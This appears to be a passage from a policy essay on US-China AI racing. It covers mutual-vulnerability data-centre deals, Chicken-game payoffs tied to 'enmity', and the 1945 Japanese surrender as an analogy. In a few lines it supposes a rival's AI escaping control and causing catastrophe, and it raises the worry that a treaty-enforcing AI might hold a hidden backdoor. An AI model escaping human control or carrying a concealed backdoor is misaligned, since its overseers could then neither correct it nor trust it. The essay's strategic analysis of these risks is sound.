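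*AI 2040* relies on mutual vulnerability instead of trust. Some Chinese data centres would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, so each government could destroy much of the other's computing power if it broke the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a government might be tempted to seize or destroy these data centres first, or to attack after a false alarm. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether a rival's AI has become dangerous. A country whose economy relied less on AI could also start the destruction to gain an advantage. Despite these serious problems, the arrangement gives the weaker side a way to retaliate, which a written promise doesn't.

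States might eventually write a promise into the AI itself. In the last stage of *AI 2040*, AI systems that people have good reason to trust control the nuclear weapons and refuse to help anyone carry out a coup. An AI could similarly uphold a treaty long after the leaders who signed it had died. The loser would need to check that the AI had no hidden backdoor and that the winner wasn't building another AI without the promise. This method would also require someone to have solved the control problem already, so it can't make the race to that point any safer.

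### Whether cheaper defeat would invite a rival to race

A state that finds defeat tolerable may be easier to pressure into giving way. In the game of Chicken described earlier, two states with an enmity of 0.4 each get 0.8 if both hold back, while a state that races gets 1 if the other gives way. A state should therefore break the truce if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will give way, and making defeat less harmful to the rival makes the rival more likely to do so.

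A guarantee that protects both sides reduces this temptation, because it also makes holding back more attractive to the stronger state. If both had an enmity of 0.1, mutual restraint would be worth 0.95 to each. Breaking the truce would then benefit only a state at least 95% sure that its rival would yield, and it would gain just 0.05 if the rival did. The worst arrangement is a one-sided guarantee, in which A reassures B but is still terrified of losing.

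If both states would otherwise have raced, having one yield is slightly safer in Roussel and colleagues' model. Yielding does harm when the two had a working pause that depended on each side's threat to resume racing, because a state that no longer minds losing has less reason to carry out that threat.

Politicians who call defeat tolerable might also weaken public resistance to a reckless rival. Suppose catastrophe is a loss of 100 points and subordination a loss of 10, and the rival's AI has a 30% chance of escaping control and causing catastrophe. The expected loss from letting the rival win is then 37 points, 30 from the chance of catastrophe and 7 from the chance of subordination. Someone who heard only that defeat meant a loss of 10 points would badly underestimate the danger.

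Losing to a rival and losing control of AI are separate dangers, so less hostility toward a rival is no reason to tolerate an unsafe project. An escaped AI would kill everyone, including people who didn't mind losing the race. Less hostility may also make a state's warnings more persuasive, because a government that would accept a rival's safe victory can demand inspections without seeming to use safety as an excuse to slow the rival down.

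### What defeat costs and what leaders believe it costs

Leaders act on how bad they expect defeat to be, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. In July 1945 the Allies demanded Japan's unconditional surrender without saying whether Emperor Hirohito could stay on the throne. The American government had removed a passage from an earlier draft that allowed for a constitutional monarchy under his dynasty. Japanese leaders held out partly to protect the throne, but the Allies let Hirohito keep it after Japan surrendered. Historians disagree about whether a clear promise would have ended the war sooner.

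A rival that would treat the loser mildly can reduce enmity by giving evidence of that. American officials could state that they don't seek to overthrow the Chinese government, and China could treat Hong Kong and Taiwan in ways that made Americans less afraid of its rule. Statements alone are weak evidence, because a state planning conquest would make them too. Restraint that gives up an advantage now, such as sharing valuable technology or not undermining a rival's deterrent, is better evidence, though it still can't prove how leaders would behave with far more power.

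If defeat really would be terrible, evidence won't lower enmity, and the only honest way to lower it is to change what would likely happen to the loser. Persuading leaders that defeat would be mild might slow the race for a while, but the people of the losing country would suffer for the mistake. A government could also discover the truth just as its rival was about to win. It would then have a strong reason to rush out whatever AI it had, with no time left to make it safe.
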